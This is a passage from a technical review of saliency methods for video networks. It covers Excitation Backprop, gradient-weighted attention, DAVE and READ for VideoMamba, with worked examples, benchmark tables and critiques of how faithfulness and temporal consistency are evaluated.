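and ignores inputs with negative weights. Suppose a unit has a probability of 0.6, and its three inputs output 2, 1 and 3 with weights 0.5, 1 and −2. The first two products are both 1, so those inputs receive 0.3 each. The third receives nothing.

The probabilities pass back from the last time step through the LSTM, which gives each frame its own set. After normalization over time, each set continues back through the image network for its frame. The calculation stops at a late convolutional layer, so each frame gets a coarse map.

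The rule requires outputs that are never negative. A standard LSTM can produce negative outputs, so Bargal and colleagues replaced its usual activation functions with rectifiers. They report similar accuracy, but the method doesn't work on a standard LSTM that is already trained.

A contrastive version repeats the calculation with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed and subtracts the result from the original. The difference is positive where the features support the class and negative where they count against it. For a basketball dunk, the ordinary version highlighted the player and the contrastive one highlighted the hoop.

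This made the contrastive version look worse on the pointing game, which counts only hits on the person. "Single frames" means an image network that processes each frame separately.

| Method | Single frames | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| Excitation Backprop | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 31.5% | 35.0% |

The contrastive maps may be faithful despite their low scores, since the hoop may well be what distinguishes a dunk from other actions in which a person stands in the middle of the picture.

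The contrastive version was better at finding when an action happens. Bargal and colleagues inserted an action into 128-frame clips of a different action and added up the values in each frame's map. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score. A detected segment counts as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the true segment is at least 0.5. "Class probability" uses the network's output at each frame instead of a map.

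| Frames in the action | Class probability | Excitation Backprop | Contrastive version | Contrastive version, length unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| 41 | 28.2% | 38.5% | 53.2% | 47.9% |
| 65 | 47.7% | 56.3% | 73.5% | 62.0% |

The last column gives some indirect evidence about temporal consistency. When the action's length isn't given, the program starts at the frame with the highest total and extends the segment in both directions until it reaches a frame with a negative total. For an overlap of 0.5 with a 65-frame action, the segment needs at least 33 frames, so the totals must often have kept their sign for that long. Because these totals cover whole frames, they don't show whether the bright spots within the frames stayed on the same content.

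The advantage disappeared on real, untrimmed videos. The frame with the highest total fell within the action 65.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the frame with the highest class probability and 57.3% for a random frame. Combining the two peaks raised the figure to 77.4%, but if a hit by either peak counted, some of that gain would come from having two guesses. Two independent random guesses could reach up to 82%.

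### Gradient-weighted attention

For transformers, saliency maps can also use the attention weights, which measure how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. These weights alone do not depend on the class, so a method by Chefer and colleagues multiplies each one by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the attention heads. Before averaging, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of −0.5 therefore gives zero, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 gives 0.2.

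To follow influence through several layers, the method starts with a matrix R that links each patch only to itself. At every layer it adds the effect of the new averages Ā:

R ← R + Ā R

*SoccerLens* (Elsharkawi, Sait et al., 2026) extends this to networks that apply attention within frames and across time separately, using a method called Chefer-T. Chefer-T keeps a second matrix for each position in the picture, which records how strongly each frame influences the others at that position. Averaging these matrices over all positions gives one weight per frame. The method then rescales each frame's spatial map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the frame's weight and enlarges it to the size of the picture.

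The maps are smooth because they are interpolated from one value per patch. But rescaling each frame separately can add flicker. And because the temporal part gives each frame a single weight, it can't mark a ball as important early in the clip and a referee as important later.

SoccerLens tests these maps on 200 clips of 30 seconds, sampled at one frame per second. For 13 kinds of event, annotators drew boxes around the evidence, such as the player taking a throw-in. "Attribution in boxes" is the share of the map inside any box, and "Temporal overlap" is the IoU between the frames the map marks as important and the frames with boxes. The first network, SigLIP, is a general vision-language network without temporal attention, and the other two are soccer networks that have it.

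| Network | Accuracy | Attribution in boxes | Brightest point in a box | Temporal overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP | 7.5% | 22.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| MatchVision | 62.5% | 39.2% | 44.3% | 15.3% |
| SoccerMaster | 66.0% | 37.0% | 49.8% | 15.4% |

Elsharkawi and colleagues conclude that the soccer networks make poor use of time and rely on shortcuts in the broadcast, such as on-screen panels. The temporal scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Annotators marked something in 2,209 of the 6,000 frames, so a map that marked every frame as important would average 36.8% overlap, more than any of the networks did. SigLIP had the highest overlap of the three networks, although its accuracy was close to chance for 13 classes.

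The way the test selects important frames also favours diffuse maps. It averages each frame's rescaled map and keeps frames above half the highest average. For example, a frame with the full weight of 1 and a single bright patch among 196 averages 0.005. A frame with half the weight and a value of 0.5 in most patches averages about 0.25, so the test keeps the second frame and drops the first, which is more important.

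None of these scores compares the maps of neighbouring frames. Such a comparison would be hard at one frame per second, since a player can cross much of the picture between samples.

### Attention at one moment

Video language models, which answer questions about a video in words, take much longer clips and are much larger networks. In *When, Where, and Why*, Kataria, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) therefore look for one important moment and make a spatial map only for that frame. For each frame, they multiply the gradient by the numbers that represent the frame's patches and add up the absolute values of the products. They then smooth these frame scores over windows of 1, 4 and 8 frames, rescale the three curves and multiply them. A frame whose score spikes alone gets a low product because its neighbours pull down the wider averages.

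The reported stability of 0.39 to 0.46 is the average rank correlation between the three smoothed curves. Noise would produce about the same value. If the frame scores in a long clip were independent random numbers, the same smoothing would give correlations of about 0.5 on average, because all three curves are computed from the same scores.

A test on the network's answers is stronger evidence. Blurring the selected frame changed the prediction 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring a random frame, so the method does tend to find frames that matter. The spatial map comes from attention alone, without gradients, so at the same frame it would be identical for "black hair" and "smiling".

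### DAVE

The attention methods above lose detail within each patch. Wróbel and colleagues designed DAVE, a method for image transformers, to remove the grain and the patch grid while keeping a value for every pixel.

A transformer layer multiplies its input X by a matrix L(X) that itself depends on the input, through the attention weights, for example. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

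derivative of L(X)X = L(X) + (change in L(X)) X

DAVE splits a layer's gradient into two parts. It keeps the effective transformation, which is what the layer does to the current input, and discards the operator variation, which describes how the layer's behaviour would change if the input changed.

An example with a single input shows why this can reduce grain. Let f(x) = (1 + 0.01 sin 100x) x. The effective transformation is the factor in front of x, which always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, so f(x) is almost equal to x. But the derivative also contains the term x cos 100x, which swings between about −1 and +1 near x = 1, so tiny changes in x can move the full derivative between about 0 and 2.

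This step would do nothing in a plain rectifier network, because the gates change only at their switching points and the operator variation is zero everywhere else. It helps when the multipliers change smoothly with the input, as in attention and smoothed rectifiers.

To suppress the patch grid, DAVE shifts or rotates the image slightly, calculates the effective transformation, moves the result back, and averages over many such changes. Evidence on an object lines up again each time the result is moved back, but the grid doesn't move with the image, so it ends up in a different place each time and averaging weakens it. DAVE then averages over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, and multiplies the result by the input.

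The maps are cleaner and stay on the same features when the picture moves slightly. Video maps need similar consistency, but Wróbel and colleagues worked with single images. On video, also shifting the clip in time would reduce flicker from blocks that span several frames, but it would average away any real bias toward certain positions, such as VideoMamba's bias toward the first frame.

Discarding the operator variation can also hide an input's influence. Suppose a motion cue, x1, determines how heavily the network weights a hand, x2, and S = x1 · x2. If DAVE treats x1 as part of the layer's matrix, it assigns all the relevance to x2, while the plain gradient assigns some to both.

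### READ, step by step

State-space networks such as Li and colleagues' VideoMamba make a similar separation possible without a backward pass. READ, from Trędowicz and colleagues, uses the fact that the network's scan becomes linear once the coefficients for a given clip are fixed. It works as follows:

1. Run the network once and keep the coefficients. At patch s, the scan updates its state by h_s = a_s h_{s−1} + v_s, where a_s is the fading factor and v_s is what the patch adds.
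2. Split the final state into one contribution per patch. Each contribution is v_s multiplied by all the fading factors that come after it. For example, if three patches add 2, 1 and 3, and the factors at the second and third steps are 0.9 and 0.5, the final state is 4.4. The contributions are 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 3, which add up to exactly 4.4.
3. Convert each contribution into a change in the class score. The network rescales its final features to a standard length before classifying them, so a contribution that only makes them longer should get no credit. READ removes that part. Because one block can change the features a lot, it averages the direction over the path from the block's input to its output.
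4. Correct for a small convolution before the scan, which mixes each patch with the three patches that precede it. READ moves the credit back by about one patch on average.
5. In each block, keep only the 96 channels with the largest weights, then reduce values on which blocks or channels disagree. If two contributions are +3 and −2, their sum is 1 and their absolute values add up to 5. READ multiplies the sum by (1/5)², which leaves 0.04.
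6. Add up the blocks and arrange the results on the grid of patches, giving one map per frame.

MambaLRP, the closest competitor, needs a backward pass and has to store the activations of every block.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared the methods on the middle-sized VideoMamba by ranking all patches of all frames together. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

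| Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Fixed map of the centre | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| READ | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |

READ scored about twice as high as Integrated Gradients, but MambaLRP scored highest on all three datasets and at all three network sizes. However, READ was better than MambaLRP at ranking whole frames on Kinetics-400 and COIN with the two larger networks. The COIN results come from about 690 clips, because most of the original videos are no longer online.

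READ took 88 milliseconds per clip, slightly less than the 97 for an efficient version of MambaLRP and far less than the 994 for Integrated Gradients. READ and MambaLRP differ more in memory use. A version of READ that processes one block at a time needed 0.05 GB beyond an ordinary forward pass, while the efficient MambaLRP needed 3.46 GB.

### Where READ stops being exact

The split in step 2 is exact within a block, but VideoMamba has 24 blocks at this size, and later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. READ treats each block's output as if it reached the classifier unchanged, so the final map only approximates each patch's effect on the class score.

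READ can also assign relevance to the wrong frame because the blocks mix information across frames. After the first block, the features at a patch in frame 7 already contain information from other frames. If a late block uses those features, READ assigns relevance to frame 7, although the evidence may have come from frame 3.

READ also gives patches no direct credit for influencing the coefficients it holds fixed. An experiment by Trędowicz and colleagues suggests that this omission could be large. They ran one clip through the network while replacing some internal values with those from another clip. Replacing only the gate that scales each block's output produced the other clip's predicted class in 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2 and 92% on Kinetics-400. Replacing all the scan's coefficients instead did so in 2% and 0% of pairs, respectively.

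They take this as support for READ because its formula includes the gate. But the gate's value comes from the clip, and READ doesn't trace which patches set it. If the gate largely determines the class, the patches that set the gate may matter more than their scan contributions suggest. The experiment used only 40 clip pairs per dataset and did not test the maps.

The clean-up in step 5 also helps make the maps readable. Half of READ's total attribution falls on only 1.9% to 2.8% of the patches, compared with 6.6% to 8.6% for MambaLRP and 10.8% to 12.2% for Integrated Gradients. Making the map sparser can reduce faithfulness on one dataset and coincide with a gain on another. On Something-Something v2, the corrections lowered READ's score for ranking whole frames from 0.174 to 0.154, while on Kinetics-400 they raised it from 0.128 to 0.144.

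### From pixels to patches

Neither READ nor MambaLRP includes a measurement of agreement between neighbouring frames, and patches can exaggerate this agreement. A VideoMamba patch covers 16 × 16 pixels. If the gymnast's hand moves five pixels per frame, it stays in the same patch for about three frames, so the map can remain steady without following the hand. When the hand crosses into the next patch, the bright square jumps by 16 pixels.

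A patch value can also hide positive and negative relevance that cancel within the patch, as a signed average over a superpixel can. Enlarging the map can't recover the lost detail, even with smooth interpolation between patches.

Trędowicz and colleagues found Integrated Gradients much more scattered than READ on the same grid, so pooling pixels into patches does not explain all of the difference in readability. They did not include the plain gradient in that comparison. Averaging it over the same patches, once with signs and once with absolute values, would show how much of its noise pooling removes without a change to the backward rule.
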